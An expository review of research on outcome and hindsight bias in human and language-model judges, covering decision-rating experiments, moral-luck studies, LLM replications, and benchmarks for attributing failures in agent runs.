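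Jia found significant effects of this kind in all six models from 2026, four of the five from 2025, and none of the three from 2024 in which they could be measured. Size doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, showed no effect, while a much smaller 2026 model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time showed one. The newer models were also trained on more recent data, and Jia can't say whether the data or a change in training methods is responsible.

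Remembering the results didn't always go with acting on them. Llama 3.1 70B could recall market movements through the end of its training data, but adding a date to the prompt didn't change its hypotheses. Qwen3.6-27B could work out the date of an undated snapshot in only 9% of months, yet it reacted strongly when given the date. Jia cautions that a model may be drawing on its general knowledge of a period rather than recalling the exact outcome. The study counts pessimistic hypotheses instead of asking for probabilities, so its figures can't be compared with Fischhoff's or Jhang's.

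Removing the date removes only part of the effect, since other clues in the prompt accounted for 57% of it in GPT-5.4-mini. Telling models to forget doesn't solve the problem either. Jia cites *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), which found that models told to ignore everything after a certain date still differed by 52% in performance from models that really didn't know. In Jhang's experiment, by contrast, most models told to set aside a result in the prompt came within a few points of their foresight estimates.

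A cleaner test uses events from after the model's training data end, but the official end date is only a rough guide. Jia located the point where each model stopped recalling outcomes, which ranged from eight months before the company's stated date to, in one case, a month after it. The measurements also depend on how the model is run. When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at a higher numerical precision, the effect of the date fell from 19.3 points to 5.6, no longer distinguishable from zero.

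An agent's new run on a private task can't be in the judge's training data, so for most agent developers, a result shown in the prompt is a bigger concern than one the judge remembers from training. Memory matters more when the agent works on historical data or on a public benchmark whose answers were online before the judge's training ended.

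## How the result changes the rating of the decision

Baron and Hershey ran an early outcome-swap test in which they stated the odds, to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias. They asked 20 University of Pennsylvania students to rate 15 short medical cases. In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in the other.

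The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). A rating of 0 meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. The instructions reminded them to rate "the quality of thinking that went into" the decision.

On life expectancy alone, the operation is the better choice. The man can expect ten more years without it and an average of 13.8 with it, based on a 92% chance of living about fifteen more years and an 8% chance of dying from the operation. Baron and Hershey chose the 8% figure after a pilot study to make the choice feel difficult.

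| Decision | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart operation, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Heart operation, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Liver operation, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| Liver operation, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Ordering a test that could not change the best treatment | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
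| Choosing between two equally good tests, test points to disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
| Choosing between two equally good tests, test points to disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

Success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. The last two rows also have a correct rating to compare against. It is 0, because Baron and Hershey set the accuracy of the two tests so that either would lead to a cure about 59% of the time. The students' ratings were close to 0 when the patient recovered and more than a point below 0 when the patient didn't.

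Students showed no bias in 46% of pairs, giving both versions the same rating. They rated the success higher in 44% of pairs and the failure higher in 9%. Each student saw both versions, spaced well apart, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which a judge who sees only one version can't do.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the results into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had rated successes higher on average. Four students said they had ignored the results, but they had rated successes between 0.29 and 1.43 points higher.

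### Gambles, competence and trust

A student might suspect that the physician knew more than the case said, or that the patient died because the physician was a poor surgeon. Baron and Hershey's later experiments ruled out both possibilities.

One experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Forty students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, their average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, the rating also depended on how the gamble would have turned out. It was 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won. The judge of an agent could be in a similar position if the log shows that another option would have worked on the run where the agent's choice failed.

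In another experiment, the physician who made the decision did not perform the operation and had no say in who did. Students rated the decision and predicted the physician's future competence, as a guide for other patients. Baron and Hershey excluded each rating that a student thought the outcome should affect. The remaining ratings were still slightly higher after successes, by 2.9 points out of 60 for the decision and 3.4 out of 100 for competence. Some of the students who defended using the outcome thought of luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

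In the last experiment, 111 students in Baron's decision-making course said how willing they were to let another student choose decks for them, before and after learning what that student had done. The decks were the two described earlier, a half-red deck and a mystery deck. In two of the four versions, the other student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching was sensible after a losing black card but not after a winning red one, so the loser was the better decision-maker. Yet outcome bias led students to prefer the worse one. Of the 14 who changed their minds about the winner, 13 became more willing to trust that person, and of the 15 who changed their minds about the loser, 12 became less willing.

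Bad results often come from bad decisions, and Baron and Hershey suggest that people apply this useful rule even where it doesn't hold. They also suggest that a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it, so a death makes the 8% risk seem more important. They tested the second idea by asking students how important each argument was. The ratings shifted as predicted when physicians chose the operation, but not when patients chose it or when the decision was about a test, so attention can explain only part of the effect.

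### Larger samples and practising physicians

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. When the physician decided, the average rating was 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient decided, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77. The differences in the original study were 0.53 and 0.21. The two designs aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect larger effects when nobody can repeat an earlier answer.

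The replication also complicates the claim that outcome bias violates people's own principles. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, people gave an average answer of about 4.3 out of 5, where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people, about 6% of the sample, said that they probably or definitely should not, whereas 29 of 33 students in the 1988 competence experiment had said that the outcome should not affect the rating. Those 44 people still rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after success, so the original finding holds for them.

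University students may have different principles from a general online sample. People may also have understood the question differently, since a good decision-maker does consider possible outcomes. And they answered it just after rating the decision, so they may have wanted to defend their rating. In any case, most people in the replication saw nothing wrong with using the result.

Aiyer and colleagues added questions about responsibility and about what others would do. People held the decision-maker more responsible for a success than for a failure (6.01 against 5.51 on a seven-point scale). Those who read that the operation succeeded also thought it more likely that most people would choose it. In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome effect, and responsibility did not explain the effect.

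The heart case also appears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people. They rated the physician's decision at 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure, and at 1.64 and 1.04 in a later wave.

Professionals also show the effect in their own field. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, four descriptions of care. They randomly told each doctor that the patient did well, that the patient did badly, or nothing about the result. The doctors said whether the care was adequate and estimated how likely a bad result had been.

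| Case, with the quality of care set in advance | Called adequate: bad / no / good result | Judged chance of a bad result: bad / no / good result |
|---|---|---|
| Headache, excellent care | No reliable difference | 8% / 7% / 7% |
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44% / 84% / 88% | 32% / 15% / 20% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 9% / 31% / 43% | 44% / 32% / 32% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5% / 8% / 24% | 62% / 49% / 38% |

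The doctors who read no result provide a baseline that the heart-case studies lack. For the abdominal pain, approval without a result was 84%. A bad result cut it by 40 percentage points, and a good one barely changed it. For the chest pain, only 8% approved of the poor care without a result. A good result tripled that rate, while a bad one changed it little. These differences partly reflect how much room each rate had to rise or fall, but they still mean that a reviewer who sees only the cases that ended badly will miss a good deal of poor care.

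The headache case shows that the result doesn't always change the rating. Plaum and colleagues suggest that all the doctors recognised the bad result as rare, whichever version of the case they read. Years of experience made no difference to the ratings in any of the cases.

Nobody told these doctors the odds, so part of the shift may be reasonable. In three of the four cases, a bad result raised both the judged risk and the rate of disapproval, so the higher judged risk may have lowered the ratings.

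### How much of the effect runs through probability

If outcome bias were only a consequence of hindsight bias, correcting the judged probability would also correct the rating. Kneer and Skoczeń tested this in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), which measured probability, negligence, blame and punishment together in ten experiments with 2,043 people in total.

Their main story is about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers sleep near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she doesn't expect a flood, so she spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens for the workers. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the lodgings and kills a worker and two children.

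Readers rated how likely a flood had been, whether Ms. Russel had good reason to expect none, whether she should have known of a substantial risk (negligence), and how much blame and how much punishment she deserved. The table shows the difference between the ratings for the two endings, in standard deviations. Kneer and Skoczeń reversed the second rating, so a higher number means less reason to feel safe.

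| Judgment | One ending | One ending, after estimating the risk first | One ending, with an expert's 5% estimate | Both endings side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.26 or less |
| Lack of good reason to expect no flood | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.26 or less |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

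Kneer and Skoczeń used the first column's data for a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate judgments. Nearly all of the effect on blame passed through two of them. The flood made people think that Ms. Russel had less reason to feel safe, which made her seem more negligent and so more blameworthy. Once the analysis accounted for those two judgments, the remaining effect on blame was not statistically significant. For punishment, the two judgments explained only about a third of the effect, and people also wanted to punish her more because of the deaths themselves, whatever they thought of the risk.

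*No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2018) traced the effect of outcomes on moral judgments to perceived negligence, and ultimately to perceived probability. Nobes (2023) also found that outcomes affected blame mainly through perceived negligence. Punishment was high only when the person seemed negligent and the result was bad.

However, mediation analysis can't establish which judgment came first. Someone who already blames Ms. Russel may call the flood likely to justify the blame, and the statistics would look much the same. A better test is to fix the probability and measure blame. In the third column, all readers learned that an expert had put the chance of a flood at 5%. The gap in judged probability almost vanished, but blame still differed by 0.38 standard deviations, a little over half of the original gap.

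Kneer and Skoczeń repeated all of this with a second story, about a man who test-drives a repaired car at high speed through a usually deserted intersection. In this story, an expert estimate reduced the gap in blame only from 0.52 to 0.40, and the gap in punishment from 1.45 to 1.12. Judging by these experiments, correcting the probability removes between a quarter and a half of the shift in blame, whereas the mediation analysis had suggested that it would remove nearly all of the shift.

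Stating the odds may not fully control what probability readers believe either, because more than half of the readers still put the risk of a flood above the expert's 5%. Baron and Hershey also stated the odds but didn't ask students what they believed. Some of the effect they attributed to the direct route could therefore have come from students who doubted the 8%. The odds of a fair roulette wheel would be harder to doubt, and the wheel also produced a clear effect.

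If a model behaved like these readers, it would rate a failed call to A higher when the log included A's 90% success rate, but still lower than a successful call.

Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, found even less evidence that outcomes affect ratings of a decision by changing how probable the outcome seems. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, they asked 282 people in Britain and Germany to rate, on four-point scales, how successful the Games had been, how foreseeable that was, and how good the decision to choose London had been. With foreseeability held constant, each extra point of perceived success was associated with a decision rating 0.60 points higher in Britain and 0.57 points higher in Germany. Each extra point of foreseeability was associated with a rating only 0.15 and 0.23 points higher. The indirect effect of success on the decision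 rating, through foreseeability, was about 0.04 in Britain and 0.03 in Germany, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment's. Everyone knew how the Games had gone, so the study has no comparison group that didn't know the result and can't measure hindsight bias. People who like London or the Olympics may also have given high ratings to everything. Still, the difference from the flood story makes sense. Judgments of negligence depend on how large the risk seems, because negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. But choosing a host city can look like a good decision just because people enjoyed the Games.

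Blank and colleagues also point out that "decision" has two meanings. After a delicious meal, people naturally say that ordering the fish was a good decision. They mean the whole event, including how the fish tasted, not how carefully anyone chose it. In Blank and colleagues' data, three questions about the process (whether it was transparent, fair and well informed) formed one group, and the question about whether it was a good decision overall fell outside that group. Asking a language model whether a step was "good" is ambiguous in the same way. Asking about the quality of the thinking, as Baron and Hershey did, reduces the ambiguity.

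### When one person sees both results

The last column of the flood table comes from 84 people who read both endings, one about Ms. Russel and one about an otherwise identical Ms. Miller. Most of the gaps were much smaller. On each question except punishment, more than 60% of the readers gave the two farmers the same rating; on punishment, 49% did. In the car story, 86% gave both drivers the same blame, but only 48% gave them the same punishment.

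Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people don't think a result should change ratings of probability, negligence or blame, so the gaps between groups that each saw only one ending are errors by people's own standards. But about half of the readers openly punish the unlucky person more. Seeing both endings still cut the gap in punishment roughly in half, so a result may influence punishment in a single case more than people would endorse.

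This argument is incomplete for probability estimates. Readers of the first version don't know the flood risk, so a flood is some evidence that it was high. Suppose a reader finds risks of 10% and 30% equally plausible. By Bayes' rule, the reader should estimate the risk at 25% after a flood and about 19% after a dry year. A reader who sees one flooded farm and one dry farm with the same risk should estimate 24% for both. Perfectly rational readers would therefore also disagree if they each saw one ending and agree if they saw both. Nobes also asks whether such effects are hindsight bias or rational updating. The expert's figure of 5% removes most of this problem, so the difference in blame that remained in that experiment is better evidence of bias than the difference in the first one.

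In another experiment, readers became more consistent even without two farmers when they read both possible endings and then learned which one had happened. Their gap in blame was 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 for readers who saw a single ending, and their gap in punishment was 0.44, compared with 1.22. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the ending (second column of the table) helped much less.

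Like the reader with one ending, a judge of agent runs usually sees only one result. If the transcript shows that A failed, nothing prompts the judge to consider how it would have rated the same decision if A had worked.

### The same stories given to language models

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), Almeida, Nunes and colleagues repeated two of Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story experiments with four language models. They used the one where readers estimate the risk before learning the ending and the one with both endings. They collected 100 responses per model for each experiment, but some models often failed to answer in the required format.

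| Judge | Usable responses: one ending / both endings | Shift with one ending | Shift with both endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 175 / 84 | Five of six judgments, by 0.46 to 0.83 | Blame by 0.49, punishment by 0.63, the rest by 0.26 or less |
| GPT-4 | 99 / 99 | All six, by at least 1.43 | Only blame and punishment |
| Claude 2.1 | 77 / 86 | All six, by at least 1.43 | All but the probability of a flood, by 1.73 to 6.37 |
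| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 54 / 90 | All six, by at least 1.43 | Five judgments, by 3.32 to 6.01 |
| Gemini Pro | 28 / 27 | Only the two probability judgments, by 3.00 and 2.70 | None reliably |

The shifts are again in standard deviations, and the sixth judgment is recklessness, or whether Ms. Russel knew of a substantial risk. In the one-ending experiment, the largest shift in any model was 5.97, about seven times the largest in people. Part of that gap comes from the unit, because repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people, so the same change in the average rating covers more standard deviations. The models' answers had a little over half the spread of the human ones, which would turn a human effect of 0.83 into about 1.5. That is near the bottom of the range for the three models that shifted on every judgment, so the models' average ratings must also have moved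 further than people's.

Seeing both endings had no consistent effect on the models. GPT-4's responses resembled those of the human readers but were more consistent. It put the probability of a flood at 50% for both farmers in all 99 responses, but gave the unlucky one more blame and punishment. In Claude 2.1, the gap between the two farmers fell from 5.77 to 1.73 for negligence but rose from 4.47 to 6.37 for blame, and most of Llama 2's gaps grew.

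Some of the differences may also be noise. The two groups of Llama 2 responses differed by 0.60 standard deviations in their risk estimates even before the ending was revealed, when the questions were identical. Only 54 of the 100 responses were usable, and removing the rest may have left different kinds of answers in the two groups. Gemini Pro's results come from fewer than 30 responses in each experiment.

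These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023, and Almeida and colleagues told them to answer with numbers only and not to explain their reasoning. Current model judges usually write out an analysis before giving a score. The experiments also did not state the risk of a flood, so they cannot separate hindsight bias, outcome bias and reasonable updating.

Few, if any, published outcome-swap tests seem to have used models from 2025 or 2026 to rate a decision with known odds. Nakayashiki comes closest by assigning good and bad results to the same tool choice, but measures which tool a model picks next rather than how it rates the original choice. In the experiments described earlier, Jhang used current models but asked them only for probabilities.

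Research on other biases suggests that the result may affect newer models' ratings less, but the effect may not have disappeared. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of evidence affected GPT-4o's legal judgments. GPT-5.2 showed a similar but weaker effect, and changes to the prompt did not reliably remove it.

The missing test would be easy to run on the call to A, with both tools' records in the prompt and a third version that reports no result. The heart case would be a poor choice for this test. More than a thousand publications cite Baron and Hershey's paper, so a current model may well have learned the case, and the answer researchers consider unbiased, from its training data.

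### What fine-tuning adds

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the text in a very large collection, then fine-tune it on example answers and human preferences so that it follows instructions. A tendency to judge decisions by their results could come from either stage.

The most relevant evidence concerns a different effect, in which people judge a harmful side effect to be more intentional than a helpful one. In the philosopher Joshua Knobe's original story, a company chairman approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will also harm the environment, and says he doesn't care about that. In a second version, the programme will help the environment, and he doesn't care about that either. Almeida and colleagues report that 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally. When they gave both stories to GPT-4,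 Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, the models always called the harm intentional and never called the help intentional.

This isn't outcome bias as defined here, because the chairman knows about the side effect in advance and luck plays no part. But in both effects, whether the result is good or bad changes a judgment about the person who caused it.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compares pretrained and fine-tuned versions of the same models on 80 such stories, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. Each model rated how intentional the side effect was, from 0 to 10, 283 times per story. The table shows the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

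| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people who answered 20 of the stories had a gap of 3.15. In every model, the gap was much larger after fine-tuning than before. It also grew with model size in the three Gemma models, but not in the two Llama models.

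The small gap in the pretrained models doesn't establish that fine-tuning creates the effect, because their ratings may have little to do with the story. A pretrained model continues text and often doesn't follow instructions, so when prompted for a number from 0 to 10, it may just produce a plausible one. That would give averages near the middle of the scale and almost no gap, which is what the pretrained models showed. Researchers could check this by testing whether the same models rate deliberate harm higher than accidents. If they don't, the small gap is weak evidence about bias.

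Raimondi and colleagues favour an explanation between the two. They think the pretraining text already contains the human asymmetry, and that fine-tuning for consistent, humanlike answers brings it out.

Raimondi and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the effect arises. A model processes text in layers, each passing numerical activations to the next. They ran a story through both versions of a model, replaced the fine-tuned version's activations at one layer with those from the pretrained version, and let the fine-tuned version finish. At the layer where this worked best, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0 in Mistral 7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. Average scores on four standard benchmarks fell by 1.5 percentage points or less.

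Replacing all the activations at layer 15 discards everything that the fine-tuned version computed in its first 15 layers, which leaves a hybrid with a pretrained first half and a fine-tuned second half. The experiment therefore shows that the fine-tuned second half doesn't produce the gap alone, but the cause could lie anywhere in the first half. Raimondi and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect sits in a small set of middle-to-late layers, which is a stronger conclusion than the method supports.

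The comparison doesn't separate fine-tuning on example answers from training on human preferences either. That distinction would matter to a developer who wants a less biased judge, because the two methods use different data. If human raters prefer answers that condemn people who cause harm, preference training could teach a model to condemn them too, even when bad luck caused the harm.

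## Which step of a failed run gets the blame

To explain why a run failed, a judge has to find the step that caused the failure. The last step is easy to blame because it comes just before the bad result and often contains the error message. A judge who blames it for that reason will miss earlier mistakes that made the failure likely, and training on the judge's verdicts will correct the wrong behaviour.

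### How people blame events in a sequence

Miller and Gunasegaram (1990), in *Temporal order and the perceived mutability of events*, asked people about a game in which two players each toss a coin and both win $1,000 if the coins match. The first player tosses heads, the second tosses tails, and neither wins. The tosses contributed equally, since the players would have won if either coin had landed the other way. Yet most people found it easier to imagine the second toss coming out differently, and they expected the second player to feel guiltier and get more of the blame. When people imagine how the players could have won, they seem to treat the first toss as settled and change the second.

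Spellman (1997), in *Crediting causality*, proposed that people assign responsibility by how much each event changes the probability of the outcome. The players have a 50% chance of winning before the game, and still have 50% after the first toss, whichever way the coin lands. The second toss lowers it to 0%, so that toss accounts for the whole drop.

The same rule can put most of the blame on an early event. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of writing a correct report. It opens last year's spreadsheet by mistake, which cuts the chance to 20% rather than zero because the agent might still notice the date. It doesn't notice, copies the figures and sends the report. Opening the wrong file accounts for 60 of the 80 percentage points lost, and everything afterwards accounts for the other 20.

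In *When contributions make a difference*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) studied how people assign blame and credit in team games where the players took turns. People gave the last player less blame or credit if the team's result was already certain before that player's turn, but only if the player knew it was certain. Even then, they blamed a last player who did badly more than one who did well. People seem to consider both whether a contribution mattered and whether it would have mattered if things had gone slightly differently.

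So late events should attract more blame when the events are independent and the outcome stays open until the end, and early events should attract more when later events depend on them. Most agent runs are more like the spreadsheet example than the coin game, because each action depends on what the agent has already seen and done.

Bad luck can still make the chance of success drop most at a single late step. Before choosing a tool, an agent that picks A and B equally often has a 75% chance of exporting its file. Choosing A raises the chance to 90%, and A's failure lowers it to 0%. If the log records a call and its result as one step, the judge sees a 75-point drop at that step, although the agent's choice raised the chance by 15 points.

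### The decisive step and the Who&When benchmark

Researchers who test language models on this task usually ask for the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Zhang and colleagues formally defined this step for Who&When, the benchmark they built from failure logs of multi-agent systems. Under their definition, a mistaken action at step t is decisive if the run would succeed after that action was replaced with a correct one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted so that they are correct too. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one is the answer.

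If adjusting the later steps means that the agent does everything right from step t onwards, then correcting its first mistake will always make the run succeed, provided the task is possible. On a literal reading, the decisive step is therefore the first mistake, even a trivial one that the agent soon corrected. The people who labelled the logs looked for the most serious mistakes instead, and Zhang and colleagues admit that severity can be subtle and even subjective.

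Who&When contains 184 labelled failures on questions that require web research, file handling or calculation. In 126 of them, software assembled the team of agents, and these logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours in total on the labels. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers and settled those by discussion.

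Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking GPT-4o for the decisive step. In the first, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In the third, a binary search, it picks the half of the log it thinks contains the mistake, then sees only that half and picks again, until one step is left. Each pair of figures in the table gives the accuracy when the prompt included the correct answer to the question and when it did not.

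| Procedure | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 54% / 51% | 13% / 14% | 55% / 53% | 5% / 4% |
| Step by step | 35% / 26% | 26% / 15% | 34% / 33% | 7% / 9% |
| Binary search | 44% / 30% | 24% / 17% | 52% / 36% | 7% / 7% |
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent at fault but worst for finding the exact step. In the long logs, though, 43% of the judge's answers with this procedure were within five steps of the labeled step, compared with 34% for step-by-step reading. In logs of more than 90 steps, accuracy on the exact step fell to nearly 0% for all three procedures.

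In Zhang and colleagues' figures, giving the model the correct answer improved its accuracy in choosing the agent by 2 to 16 percentage points. It didn't consistently improve the choice of step, although they write that it improved accuracy in every case. In short logs, it clearly helped the model choose the step when the model read step by step or used binary search, but it made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy in the other case. In long logs, the number of steps chosen correctly changed by at most one log. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the outcome, because a model asked to explain a failure knows that the run failed whether or not it sees the correct answer.

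Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* reports these accuracies for the exact step:

| Model | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

The 52% and 39% appear to be the best results on the benchmark so far, although the study didn't include newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol. Judging by the exact percentages, it used only 28 long logs, so the two Opus models differ by just one log on that set. The study concludes that accuracy doesn't rise consistently with model size. That holds among the seven small open models it tested, but they all scored far below every model in the table, with at most 22% on short logs and 11% on long ones using the same kind of prompt.

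Specialised training can help a small model identify the decisive step in a failed run. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model propose a step, had three more copies criticise the proposal, and fine-tuned the first copy on the criticism. Its accuracy on short logs reached 38%, compared with 19% for the same model when it simply read the whole log.

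Some of these scores are less impressive than they look, because the labels aren't spread evenly over the runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, scored rules that don't use the log's content. In the short logs, always naming the second step is right 26% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o's best procedure in the original paper. In the long logs, the best fixed choice is the ninth step, which is right 13% of the time. The 2026 models score well above both figures, so they must be using some of that content.

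### Where judges place the blame

Naagarajan and Streif also looked at where a judge's answers fall within a run. Their runs come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and software checks the final state of the database. One set contains 39 failures by an airline agent based on Llama 3.1 70B. In the 32 runs with at least six steps, GPT-4o blamed one of the first two steps 18 times and found the labelled step only 6 times. It found the labelled step in all seven shorter runs. Overall, it was right in 13 of the 39 runs, or 33%, while a rule that always names the last step is right in 67%.

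Much of this apparent bias towards early steps comes from how Naagarajan and Streif define the label. They replay each failed run and look for the first change to the database, such as cancelling the wrong ticket, after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final state. Most failures contain no such change, because the agent left something undone. They then put the label at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end of the run.

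In one of these runs, the agent thought about the request, looked up the customer, thought again, and transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation. The label marks the transfer as the step at fault. A judge who blames the reasoning that led to the transfer gets no credit, although the agent may have decided to give up during that reasoning.

In a larger set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 (11%). The share was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. In the 38 confirmed cases that Naagarajan and Streif scored separately, the decisive step came on average 42% of the way through the run. The best of three simple rules (always blaming the first, middle or last step) was right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing at 43%. Guessing does so well because many of the runs are very short.

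Naagarajan and Streif also tested the effect of the definition directly, using a different judge, Mistral Small 24B. When they told the judge that the label for an unfinished task is the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy on the 70B agent's runs rose from 5% to 31%, and its average answer moved from 28% to 73% of the way through the run. On a smaller agent's airline runs, accuracy rose from 41% to 85%. A rule that always names the last step still did better, scoring 67% on the first set of runs and 88% on the second.

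The replay label also differs from the Who&When label when an early error leads to a late, irreversible action. In the spreadsheet example, opening the wrong file is the earliest mistake, but the agent can still recover until it sends the report. The Who&When label is therefore opening the file, while the replay label would be sending the report. The same answer from a judge can be right under one definition and wrong under the other. GPT-4o's 18 early choices out of 32 show that it doesn't automatically blame the last step, but they are weak evidence that it blames too early.

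Some evidence also suggests that judges wrongly blame agents that act late in a run. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, the agents that judges most often blamed by mistake included a verification expert in the short logs and a web-browsing agent in the long ones. Xia and colleagues think this happens because such agents work late in the process, when earlier mistakes first become visible. For example, a careless judge might blame a checker for a missing price that the checker only discovered. But these agents are also among those most often at fault, so a judge that had learned only which kinds of agent tend to fail would make similar errors, wherever in the run those agents acted.

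Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison because a written solution usually has an identifiable first wrong step. Naagarajan and Streif gave two small judge models flawed solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which people have labelled the first error. Depending on the problem set, the labelled errors came on average 39% to 43% of the way through the solution, and the steps the judges picked came 41% to 55% of the way through. Any bias these judges had towards late steps was slight.

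These results don't support a general rule that judges blame the last step. But they can't show whether a bad ending makes a judge more likely to blame a later step, because no experiment shows the judge the same run with two different endings. A direct test would keep the first 20 steps of a run fixed, vary only the chance outcome of the last step, and check whether the judge blames a different step.

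### Failure information inside the model

A model's activations may contain signs of the right step even when the model names the wrong one. *A Mechanistic Study* tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read those activations. The researchers recorded the activations of seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, at the end of every step in the Who&When logs. They trained a probe to tell labelled steps from the others, then took the step with the highest score as the probe's answer.

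The probes found the right step in 37% to 48% of short logs and 18% to 29% of long ones. The best of three prompting methods found it in 11% to 24% of short logs and 4% to 18% of long ones. The largest gap on short logs was for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probe scored 48% and the best prompting method scored 14%.

The study concludes that the models contain information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers. To bring it out, the researchers identified attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier text to use, whose attention often fell on the labelled step. They fed those heads' choice into other heads that strongly influence the written answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 14% to 30% on short logs and from 7% to 11% on long ones.

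The comparison with prompting isn't quite fair, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the prompted model was not. In the short logs, the labelled steps cluster near the start, and activations may well carry information about a step's position, so the probe could have learned partly to pick early steps. But always naming the second step scores only 26%, and the probe scores 48%, so position is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

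The probes also help test whether a judge needs to know how a run ended. These models read from left to right, so the probe scored each step without information about later steps, unless the start of the prompt revealed some. On short logs, a probe on a small model still came within five points of GPT-5.6 Terra. However, its training labels came from people who had read the whole run, so hindsight could have entered through the labels.

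### Whether one step is to blame

All of this assumes that a failed run has one decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption. For the study, three experts with at least five years of experience in AI reviewed 289 execution logs, most of them longer than the short logs in Who&When. Each expert worked alone, marked every step as contributing to the failure or not, and wrote what the agent should have done instead.

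All three experts marked only 16% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Exactly two experts marked 28%, and only one marked the remaining 56%. By these figures, when one expert marks a step, a second expert marks it too about 48% of the time. A judge that matches a single label in half of the logs may therefore do little worse than a second expert would, although the two tasks aren't the same.

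Analysts disagree partly because they have different ideas about how to do the task. In one example, an analyst blames the decision to write code because they think the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts that decision and blames a later step. Neither is obviously wrong, because both plans could have worked.

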